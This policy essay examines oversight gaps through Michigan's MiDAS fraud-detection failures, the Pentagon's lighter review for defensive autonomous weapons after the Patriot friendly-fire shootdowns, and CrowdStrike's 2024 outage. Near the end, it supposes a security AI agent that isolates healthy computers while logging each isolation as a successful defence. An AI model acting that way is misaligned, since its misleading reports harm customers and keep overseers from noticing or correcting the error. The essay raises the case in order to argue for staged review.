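A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), based on the claimants' allegations, which it had to accept at that stage of the case. MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with information from employers and other sources. When the two did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking. The questionnaire included a question about whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information to obtain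 benefits, but no explanation of what had prompted the suspicion. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud.

Some of the mismatches arose because the software could spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over every week of the quarter. Suppose a roofer earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. The even spread gives $600 a week, so the roofer appears to have hidden that income during the seven weeks on benefits.

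Michigan could demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $2,000 could become a debt of $10,000 before interest. The agency collected by seizing wages and tax refunds. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that innocent people had received fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

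MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). When the state re-examined some of them, it found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) specified that this figure applied to determinations made by the computer system, so it does not describe all the cases. The state then began reviewing a further group of about 28,000 cases, and by May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If the two groups together made up the 53,633, and each rate held throughout its group, about 37,000 accusations were wrong. Not every reversal proves innocence, since a reviewer might find only that the file contained too little evidence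 of intent. Even in those cases, a state should not impose a fourfold penalty.

After claimants had spent years in court, the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that they could seek damages for due process violations. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

The agency trusted MiDAS to make accusations that it would once have left to employees, although no statute had exempted the software from scrutiny. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, told Michigan Public that running the system without human involvement had violated federal law. In autumn 2015 the agency promised that staff would double-check the findings, but FOX 17 reported that state auditors still wanted it to better explain its accusations to the people it accused.

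The missing scrutiny would very probably have caught the fault, since the state needed only people to look at the files to discover that the accusations were wrong. An explanation would have helped too. If someone had told the roofer what he was accused of, he could have answered with a few payslips.

### Why most of the people flagged can be innocent

Buying a more accurate detector would help an agency avoid Michigan's result less than one would expect, because fraud is usually rare. Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, 1 per cent of them fraudulent, and its detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 95 per cent of the honest ones.

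| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | All claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds nearly all the fraud, but only 16 per cent of its flags are correct, because there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one and it wrongly flags about 5 per cent of the honest ones. To make even half of its flags correct without missing more fraud, the agency would have to cut that error rate to just under 1 per cent. Someone deciding whether to act on a flag therefore needs to know the share of flags that are correct, and "95 per cent accurate" is nearly useless for that decision.

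The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10 per cent of the claims were fraudulent, 68 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. Its flags are therefore more reliable when fraud is more common, but even at this rate nearly a third of the people it flagged would be innocent.

The detector is still useful because it reduces a million claims to 59,000 that deserve a second look. The harm comes from treating a flag as proof of fraud. Suppose a reviewer examines every flag, clears 90 per cent of the honest people and confirms 95 per cent of the fraud among them. False accusations then fall from 49,500 to 4,950, while the agency still catches 9,025 fraudulent claims. More than a third of the remaining accusations are false, so people also need a way to answer them. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer thinks independently. A reviewer who usually accepts the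 software's answer will repeat its mistakes, and the Colorado General Assembly sensibly defines meaningful human review as review by someone who "does not default to the system output".

A system that treats an unanswered questionnaire as an admission of fraud, and sends the questionnaire to an account that nobody reads, will accuse honest people however common fraud is. The rarity of fraud therefore does not by itself explain Michigan's false accusations.

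### Whether these laws would reach MiDAS

The 2024 Colorado act would probably not have covered MiDAS, even without its fraud exemption, because, like the EU AI Act, it applied only to systems that infer how to generate their outputs. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff explain that, when the act passed, budget analysts assumed it would not apply to any existing state computer system, because most of those systems followed legal requirements that people had programmed into a fixed algorithm. This was an assumption about costs, not a court ruling, but the description fits MiDAS well. If the same agency had used machine learning, the act would have applied, because a fraud finding that ends someone's benefits is plainly a consequential decision.

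The 2026 act has the opposite weakness. The Colorado General Assembly widened the law enough to cover a system like MiDAS, but excluded fraud prevention in the same act. The act's definition of automated decision-making technology covers any computation on personal data, including one that applies fixed rules, that produces a classification or score for use in a decision about someone. The act also covers decisions about public benefits.

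The EU AI Act also has an exception for fraud detection, but a smaller one. Point 5(b) of Annex III classifies AI used to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The Act's main duties therefore apply to a tool that rates a loan applicant as a poor risk, but not to one that flags the application as fake. Recital 58 describes a narrower group of fraud-detection systems, those that EU law provides for in financial services. The binding text has no such limit, so the exception probably also covers a fraud detector that a bank uses voluntarily.

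The exception appears in the point on credit. Point 5(a), on public benefits, has no exception for fraud. It covers AI that authorities use to assess eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, so a system that withdrew unemployment benefits because it suspected fraud would most likely be high-risk. A tool that only chose which files an investigator should open would be harder to classify. MiDAS would probably fall outside the act because it only applied fixed rules.

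| Law | Covers fixed rules? | Covers findings of benefit fraud? | Reaches MiDAS? | Reaches a machine-learning successor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (never applied) | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Colorado, 2026 (from January 2027) | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Probably not | Probably yes | Probably not | Probably yes |

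Other laws fill part of the gap. The EU's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects. Governments can authorise them, including for fraud monitoring, but only through a law that also protects the people concerned. In the United States, lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit, and states have to offer a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny. The hearing requirement already existed when Michigan introduced MiDAS, but it did little for people who never saw the accusation or who learned of it only when the state took their tax refund.

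### Secrecy and the right to answer

Supporters of the exemption make a serious argument that explanations teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. Suppose a benefits agency flags any bank account that receives payments for more than three claimants. If its letters mention this, a criminal gang will put three claimants on each account. Even if the letters reveal much less, the gang can file a hundred fake claims that differ in one detail at a time and compare the replies to work out what triggers a flag.

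Weak controls can lead to very large losses. Michigan's unemployment system was overwhelmed early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says* reports that the state was unlikely to recover most of the money it wrongly paid out. The $3.9 billion includes honest mistakes as well as fraud, but it was still a tenth of the $39 billion the state had distributed. An agency with Michigan's history could easily overcorrect for its false accusations by checking too few claims, which would also harm the people who depend on the fund.

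Another reason banks want an exemption is that other laws require many of their checks and sometimes forbid them to discuss the results. An American bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the government must not tell the customer about the report. If a state law demanded a full explanation, the bank could not obey both.

But these arguments support secrecy about methods, and most of the rights on Colorado's list do not require revealing methods. An agency can tell a claimant that an employer reported wages for the week of 3 March, and ask for payslips if the report is wrong, without disclosing which other records it checks or what score triggers an investigation. A fraudster would learn that the agency compares claims with employers' records, but this gives away little because anyone could guess it. If disclosing even one fact would reveal too much, the agency can withhold it and still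 have a person reconsider the case.

Colorado's act shows that human review and confidentiality can coexist. It requires human reviewers to understand the main factors behind a result, but nobody has to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets for this purpose. It also doesn't require any disclosure that federal law prohibits, or that would compromise a legally required programme against fraud or money laundering. These provisions would have answered most of the objections if legislators had left fraud decisions inside the act. A company that runs fraud checks by choice might still have had a fair complaint, because the protection for anti-fraud programmes covers only those "required by law", but legislators could have resolved it by deleting that phrase.

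Human review would cost money, though perhaps less than agencies fear. If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of the 59,000 flags in the example, the work would take 29,500 hours a year, or about 16 full-time employees for a million claims. Harder cases would take longer, and some fraudsters would request a review just to waste time. An agency can limit such stalling by stopping a suspicious payment immediately and reviewing the case within days, before imposing any penalty. Michigan had fewer cases to check, 53,633 in nearly two years, and eventually reviewed them, but only after it had taken people's money.

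## The Pentagon's lighter review for defensive weapons, and the Patriot shootdowns

The US Department of Defense makes most autonomous weapons pass a review by some of its most senior officials, but several kinds of defensive weapon can skip it. For example, a battery that protects a base from incoming missiles needs only the ordinary approvals for military equipment. The lighter review rests on the assumption that such weapons are fairly safe because people supervise them and they mostly shoot at missiles. In 2003, American Patriot batteries guarding troops against missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The Pentagon did not write its rule until 2012, but the shootdowns are still a good test of the assumption that such weapons are fairly safe.

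### The senior review

The rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its latest public text (2023) was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023) in *NOTEWORTHY*, who led the group that drafted the original.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is "operator-supervised" if people can also stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has chosen, as when a pilot fires a homing missile at a particular aircraft.

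An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before troops can use it. At both stages, the officials check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area they intend, and that its design accounts for risks to non-targets. They also examine the testing, the training and the legal review. At the second stage, they must also be satisfied that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it operates in unintended ways.

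The directive determines when a weapon needs extra scrutiny, as Lawfare explains, but doesn't ban any type of weapon. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not a person's approval of each shot. For a defensive battery, that might mean little more than deciding when to switch it on. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 revision did not add it.

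The senior review may be very rare. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria in seven years, or the deputy secretary of defense had waived the review, which the directive allows in cases of urgent military need. When Human Rights Watch (2023) looked into the matter, an official would not comment on individual weapons, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes the same refusal later that year. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. This requirement does not cover exempt weapons, because they need no waiver.

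### The defensive exemptions

Four groups of weapons skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons for the local defence of staffed bases, or of crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations
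- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link.

The last three groups may engage only "materiel" (equipment) targets. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes these groups as "more defensive in nature".

The directive gives no reasons for these exemptions, but the conditions suggest some. A rocket launched from a few kilometres away can land in well under a minute, and a volley of fifty leaves a crew no time to approve each shot. The battery defends a confined area that its own side can try to keep clear, and its intended targets are unmanned. Firing at nothing wastes an interceptor, while failing to fire may kill everyone in a barracks. By 2012, navies had also used automatic guns against missiles for decades, so the drafters were exempting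 a familiar kind of weapon.

These are good reasons to let the weapon fire by itself, but weaker reasons to skip the review, which takes place long before any rocket is in the air. They also fit the third group poorly, because the clause on drones does not mention fast or numerous attacks, or local defence, and no crew's life depends on the weapon.

The exemption is limited to weapons that target materiel, which the US military's dictionary has long defined to include aircraft, ships and tanks, whether or not anyone is inside. The limit therefore rules out weapons that target individual soldiers, but it doesn't restrict the exemption to weapons that shoot at missiles.

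Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how the military intends to use it, much as classification under the EU AI Act depends on a provider's stated purpose. The intended use can be hard to determine, because many existing weapons meet several of the Pentagon's definitions depending on their mode. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of C-RAM, a system that defends against rockets, artillery and mortars. The directive does forbid commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon for another purpose without the senior approval that the exemption waived.

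The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities at all, whether they attack or defend. An AI agent that guarded a military network by disconnecting suspicious computers, like the agent at the hypothetical waterworks, would be exempt from the directive's testing and training rules as well as the senior review. The Pentagon's general cybersecurity rules would still apply. The directive doesn't explain this exclusion either, although its rules about geographic areas and unintended targets would need a lot of adapting to suit software.

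### The duties that remain

Exempt weapons must still meet most of the directive's requirements. The armed service that develops one must test it realistically against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes. The service must also protect the weapon from tampering, give operators clear controls, certify their training, obtain a legal review, and watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before use.

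The exemption therefore mainly changes who checks the work. In a senior review, three officials outside the programme can block it. An exempt weapon stays in the normal acquisition process, where the service that wants it has much more influence. Only the senior review explicitly checks for risks to non-targets, although the general duty to minimise unintended engagements covers many of the same risks.

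### A directive under revision

The directive's 2023 text may change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest one available to the public.

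The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and for AI that people can control. Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might provoke such an accident to make an allied country close its bases to American forces. Such a provocation would resemble the cyberattack that Enriquez describes, in which an intruder tricks a defence into harming its owner. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, was less worried, and told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to want reliable weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a modest update to the definitions.

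Pressure for speed is especially strong for weapons against drones, many of which would fall under the defensive exemptions. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Under a memo of 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction", though legal reviews continue (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Considering the risks of delay is reasonable, since drones have flown over American bases in growing numbers. But officials who must record every refusal, but not approvals, will probably refuse less often.

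A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would help to offset the lighter review for defensive weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft would write the existing review process into law and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

### The Patriot shootdowns

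Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them largely by how they fly, and its launchers fire interceptors at those that look hostile. In one mode the crew must approve each engagement, and in another the computer fires by itself unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it appeared to the crew to be coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. They fired, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

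In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings, which identified several contributing causes. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use around the world, and were much too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The army had trained the Patriot crew to react quickly and trust the system, and had taught them about generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without any warning to the men on board, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a backup method of identification.

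The battery also had limited information because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly with a better picture of the surrounding airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would probably have changed enough for the computer to reclassify it. This finding counts against the argument that defensive weapons must act quickly, although the crew had an obvious reason not to wait because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

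The second shootdown came on 2 April, when Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre described the engagement in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the system reported the missile, a commander ordered crews to ready the launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without an order to fire.

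The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance and released a short public summary in 2005. It identified three main shortcomings:

- **Identification.** The system for querying friendly aircraft worked badly. Training exercises had repeatedly exposed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.
- **Links to other sensors.** Military planners tended to assume that radars and command posts shared and matched their data, but in practice a battery could be almost alone.
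- **Automatic operation.** Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the army taught operators to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles. The board wanted operators to have more control, with changes to the software, displays and training to make that possible.

Much of the danger came from how far friendly flights outnumbered missile attacks. By the board's count, Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,500 for every attack. If the system had handled 99.995 per cent of those flights safely, it would still have shot down two aircraft. As with Michigan's fraud accusations, most of what the system examined was innocent, so even a tiny error rate could produce about as many victims as the real threat. The board noted that many batteries could observe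 the same aircraft, which multiplied the chances of a mistake.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the army's response, put much of the blame on how people and automation worked together. He argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to know when the computer is likely to be wrong. Long quiet shifts give a crew little practice at this, so an "operator-supervised" weapon may have very little effective supervision.

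### Whether a senior review would have helped

If the Pentagon proposed Patriot today, it could probably use the lighter review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons only if they have no autonomous mode. Patriot has an automatic mode, so it would not qualify just because it also has a mode in which a crew approves each target, as with the Tornado. It would have to qualify under the exemption for operator-supervised weapons used for local defence against fast attacks. Its missile-defence role would meet those conditions on paper, although a version meant for hunting aircraft over a wide area might not.

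| Cause | Duty that now applies even to exempt weapons | What a senior review could add |
|---|---|---|
| Broad criteria for recognising missiles | Realistic testing | A direct question about risks to friendly aircraft |
| Unreliable identification of friendly aircraft | Testing, and a design that minimises failures | Power to withhold approval until someone fixes it |
| Too much trust in automatic operation | Clear controls and room for human judgement | An outside view of how crews will use each mode |
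| Training that left out false alarms | Certified training on the system's limits | A second check before use |
| Missing communications equipment | Monitoring for changes in operating conditions | Very little |

A senior review would have helped most with the identification problem. The military already knew about it, so more testing alone would have achieved little, but three officials with a veto could have forced a repair. They could not have dealt with equipment still in transit when the war began. The army needed a rule for that situation about when an isolated battery may fire, and an officer willing to enforce it.

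The shootdowns also expose a weakness in the exemption. It depends on the weapon's intended targets, but a Patriot crew may have only the computer's classification to identify what they are shooting at. When the computer labels an aircraft as a missile, the limit on targets does not protect the people aboard.

The shootdowns don't justify making Patriot always wait for human approval, because waiting during a heavy attack could kill many more people than the three who died in them. The Pentagon can keep automatic fire for such an attack and still have outsiders review, in peacetime, when crews should switch it on.

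### National security exclusions in AI law

Directive 3000.09 imposes duties even on exempt weapons, but many AI laws exclude military and security systems entirely. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by private contractors or armies. Excluded systems are exempt from both the Act's bans on certain practices and its duties for high-risk systems. The exclusion is binding because it is in an article rather than a recital.

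Recital 24 of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military, defence and national security systems: the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of member states, and the law of armed conflict is a more suitable framework for lethal force. The exclusion covers only systems used "exclusively" for these purposes, so it does not extend to every useful security product. If an army buys software to find intruders on camera footage and later lends it to the police for a football match, the Act applies to the police use, even though the loan is temporary. An agent that guards a city's water supply is not a national security system merely because the water supply matters to the nation. If an intelligence service used the same agent only on its own secret network, the Act would not apply.

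A government might invoke national security too readily. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about communications data, the Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law just by invoking it. But the law in that case had no exclusion as explicit as the AI Act's, and someone would have to know about a secret system before challenging it.

US executive policy sets separate rules for civilian and national security AI. A 2025 budget office memorandum requires civilian agencies to test high-impact AI, assess its effects, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. It doesn't cover national security systems, such as those for intelligence work and military command. NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy for these within 90 days. The new policy should be as consistent as possible with the civilian rules, but only "to the extent appropriate". The White House also ordered a classified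 annex and rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on national security AI, along with its associated guidance.

NSPM-11 requires that AI be reliable and controllable, that its use respect the Constitution, and that commanders remain accountable. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's commitment to civil liberties as "lip service". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. If so, it may also weaken a check from outside government. The government argues that no supplier should be able to switch off a system that soldiers depend on.

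These exclusions affect people far from any battlefield. Just Security's *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, which criticises similar gaps in Biden-era policy, cites a Department of Homeland Security system that uses secret algorithms to select travellers for extra checks. It also reports that in 2017 the department's inspector general criticised five trial programmes that monitored social media because they had not measured whether they worked. The department could have measured this while keeping its methods secret.

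### Secrecy and cleared inspectors

The case for secrecy is stronger for weapons than for benefit fraud, and a public hearing on Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles would be reckless. If an enemy knew exactly which speeds and angles the computer uses, it could design a missile that the computer would misclassify. It could also send cheap decoys that match the criteria, so that the battery uses up its interceptors before the real attack.

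Inspectors can review secret information without publishing it. Just Security proposes that Congress create an independent body like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes. Security agencies would follow the same baseline rules as the rest of the government, with narrow and transparent exceptions. To review weapons and military networks, the body would need staff with high security clearances and a legal right to see test results, accident reports and the systems themselves. The Defense Science Board's work on Patriot shows that this is feasible, because its members studied a weapon in wartime use and still told the public what had gone wrong.

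The inspectors could start with the written records that explain why each defensive weapon is exempt. They could choose a few weapons each year, ask what happens when a friendly aircraft fails to answer an identification query, and watch a crew handle false alarms. They could inspect a weapon already in service without delaying its use, and report urgent faults to the defense secretary and Congress. The public could learn how many weapons were exempt, how many the inspectors had examined and how many serious faults they had found, figures that would not help an enemy much.

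The Pentagon could object that it already has a testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and that giving more people access increases the risk of leaks. But the testing office belongs to the department whose weapons it tests, and the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The risk of leaks is a reason to keep the body small.

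A new body could be just as vulnerable. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. Congress would have to give inspectors fixed terms and protect them from dismissal, but the courts might not uphold that protection. Congress would also have to find people who understand automated weapons, hold clearances and have not spent their careers with the services and contractors they would inspect.

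## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, had a strict release procedure for new versions of its software and a lighter one for new threat-detection rules, much as the Pentagon has two levels of review for weapons. It released new versions in stages, but sent new rules to all its customers at once after an automated check. On 19 July 2024, a faulty set of rules crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The stricter procedure would very probably have stopped the release after a small fraction of those crashes.

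### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, is an endpoint security agent. It records events such as programs starting and files changing, and looks for combinations that suggest an attack. Depending on the customer's settings, it then either raises an alert or blocks the activity. Part of Falcon is a driver that runs inside the Windows kernel. Security vendors want kernel access because it lets their software monitor activity across the system and load early in startup, but a fault in a kernel driver can crash the whole machine.

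CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company handled the two kinds of update before the outage:

| | New versions of the program | Threat-detection rules |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Code and AI models | Patterns of suspicious behaviour |
| Checks before release | Automated and manual tests | Automated validation |
| First recipients | CrowdStrike itself, then early adopters | All customers |
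| Customer's control | Could stay one or two versions behind | No comparable choice |

A cautious hospital could therefore keep its computers on an older version of Falcon and still receive new rules at the same time as everyone else.

CrowdStrike treated the rules differently because it regards them as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". This is accurate, but the kernel driver reads the rules and acts on them, so a bad rule can do as much damage as bad code. The distinction works much like the legal definitions that keep cybersecurity software out of stricter categories, except that CrowdStrike made this distinction itself.

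Microsoft's checks had a similar limit. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a Microsoft certification programme tests each new version of Falcon for Windows with the rules in use at the time. CrowdStrike sent later rules to the certified driver without putting them through the programme.

### How the update crashed the machines

In February 2024, CrowdStrike gave Falcon a new way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which are channels that programs use to exchange data. To write a detection rule, an engineer filled in a template with 21 fields. Falcon would compare each field with one input, a piece of information about what the computer was doing, but its code supplied only 20 inputs.

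The root cause analysis traces how this mismatch led to the crash:

1. CrowdStrike's tests missed it. In all 12 automated test cases, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts any value, so Falcon never had to look up the missing input. The rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April also had a wildcard there, and they worked.
2. On 19 July CrowdStrike wrote two more rules of this type. One of them required a specific value in the 21st field.
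3. The Content Validator, the program that checked rules before release, approved both. It assumed that Falcon would supply 21 inputs.
4. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. Nothing in the code stopped it at the end of the list, so it read the next piece of memory and treated the contents as an address. The address was invalid. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read.
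5. Because the error happened in the kernel, Windows shut down the whole machine.

Many computers then crashed again at every restart because the faulty file was on the disk and the driver loaded early in startup. Microsoft examined crash reports from its customers and confirmed the out-of-bounds read. A third-party review found that attackers could not exploit the bug, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), so the outage was an error rather than a takeover.

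CrowdStrike released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were switched off or offline during that time were unaffected. Withdrawing the rules did not repair computers that could no longer start, and staff often had to fix these one at a time. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

CrowdStrike said it released the July rules partly because the earlier ones had caused no problems. That record was weak evidence that the new rules were safe, because none of the earlier rules had used the 21st field.

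The stricter procedure had also missed the mismatch, which was in the program itself and not in the rules. Version 7.11 of Falcon, which introduced the mismatch, had gone through the full set of tests and a staged release in February. The staged release didn't reveal the fault because nothing triggered it for almost five months. The July rules did trigger it, so releasing them in stages would have helped.

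### The damage

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. Although this share was small, the effects were wide because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. The outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*.

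CIO Dive puts the damage at "billions of dollars". A more exact figure would be hard to defend, and Fortune (2024) noted soon after the outage that the lost economic output was difficult to measure. No single company's accounts show the full cost of cancelled flights and postponed medical appointments, and some of the lost work was done the following week.

### An ordinary software error

AI did not cause the outage. Engineers wrote the faulty rules, and CrowdStrike describes such rules as separate from the AI models in Falcon. The models were in the part of the product that CrowdStrike released in stages. The outage is therefore not evidence about whether AI makes good security decisions.

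The outage is relevant to AI security products because they often have the same access as CrowdStrike's software and receive updates in the same way. A vendor can change an AI agent's behaviour without editing its code, for example by rewriting its standing instructions, giving it a new tool or switching to a newer model. If the vendor releases only code changes in stages, a badly worded instruction could reach every customer within minutes.

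An AI agent's mistakes might also be harder to notice. A crashed computer stops reporting to the vendor, which is a fairly obvious sign of trouble, but an agent that isolates healthy computers keeps running and may record each isolation as a successful defence. To catch this during the first stage of a release, the vendor would have to compare the rate of isolations with the usual rate and ask some customers whether the attacks were real.

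### What a staged rollout would have changed

In a staged rollout, a company sends a change to a few machines, waits, and continues only if nothing breaks. The following figures are illustrative and apply only if CrowdStrike would have stopped the July release at the end of the stage shown.

| Last stage reached | Customers' computers crashed |
|---|---:|
| CrowdStrike's own computers | 0 |
| 1% of the affected machines | 85,000 |
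| 10% of the affected machines | 850,000 |
| All of them, as happened | 8,500,000 |

Crashing 85,000 computers would still have been a serious incident, particularly if some of them were in hospitals. But it would have been 99 per cent smaller, and CrowdStrike could have concentrated its support staff on far fewer customers.

It is reasonable to assume here that CrowdStrike would have stopped. A computer with the new rules crashed the next time Windows notified Falcon of the relevant kind of activity, and the fault did not require a rare combination of hardware. Even a trial on a few of the company's own Windows machines would probably have exposed it. The Stack, a technology publication, criticised CrowdStrike for relying on a validator instead of testing how the rules behaved on real computers.

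Staging is less reliable at catching rare faults. If a rule crashed one computer in 10,000, a first stage of 85,000 machines would produce eight or nine crashes, which engineers could easily mistake for ordinary failures. But the full release would crash only about 850 machines. Staging works best against the faults that would do the most damage, as long as they appear quickly.

A fault that appears slowly can get through every stage. For example, a rule that caused trouble only at the end of the month would look harmless after a day. Waiting a month at each stage would make the rules useless against new attacks.

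### The case for fast updates

Security companies have a good reason to release updates quickly. CrowdStrike (2024) argues that regular content updates let its products adapt to emerging threats. An attacker with a new technique can use it against every customer that does not yet have a rule to detect it. Suppose attackers break into 50 unprotected computers an hour. Spreading the release of a new rule over four hours could allow up to 200 break-ins that an immediate release would have prevented, and any one of them might let ransomware into an entire company. A worm could do much more harm in that time because it spreads by itself.

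The argument is stronger still for patches, because a patch can show attackers the software flaw it repairs. In November 2026 Google reported that attackers were using language models to reverse-engineer security patches and find the weaknesses behind them (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). If a vendor gives a patch to one per cent of its customers first, attackers may be able to study it while the other 99 per cent are still vulnerable.

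But the July 2024 rules do not seem to have been urgent. CrowdStrike said they were meant to gather data on "possible novel threat techniques", and it described no attack in progress that they had to stop. A delay of several hours would probably have done customers very little harm. CrowdStrike used the fast procedure because of the type of update, and no one had to decide that this particular one could not wait. A company could instead release its rules in stages by default and let a senior engineer shorten the stages in an emergency, while still testing the rules on its own computers first.

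### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also started testing every new rule and each template field with something other than a wildcard. It hired two outside security firms to review Falcon's code.

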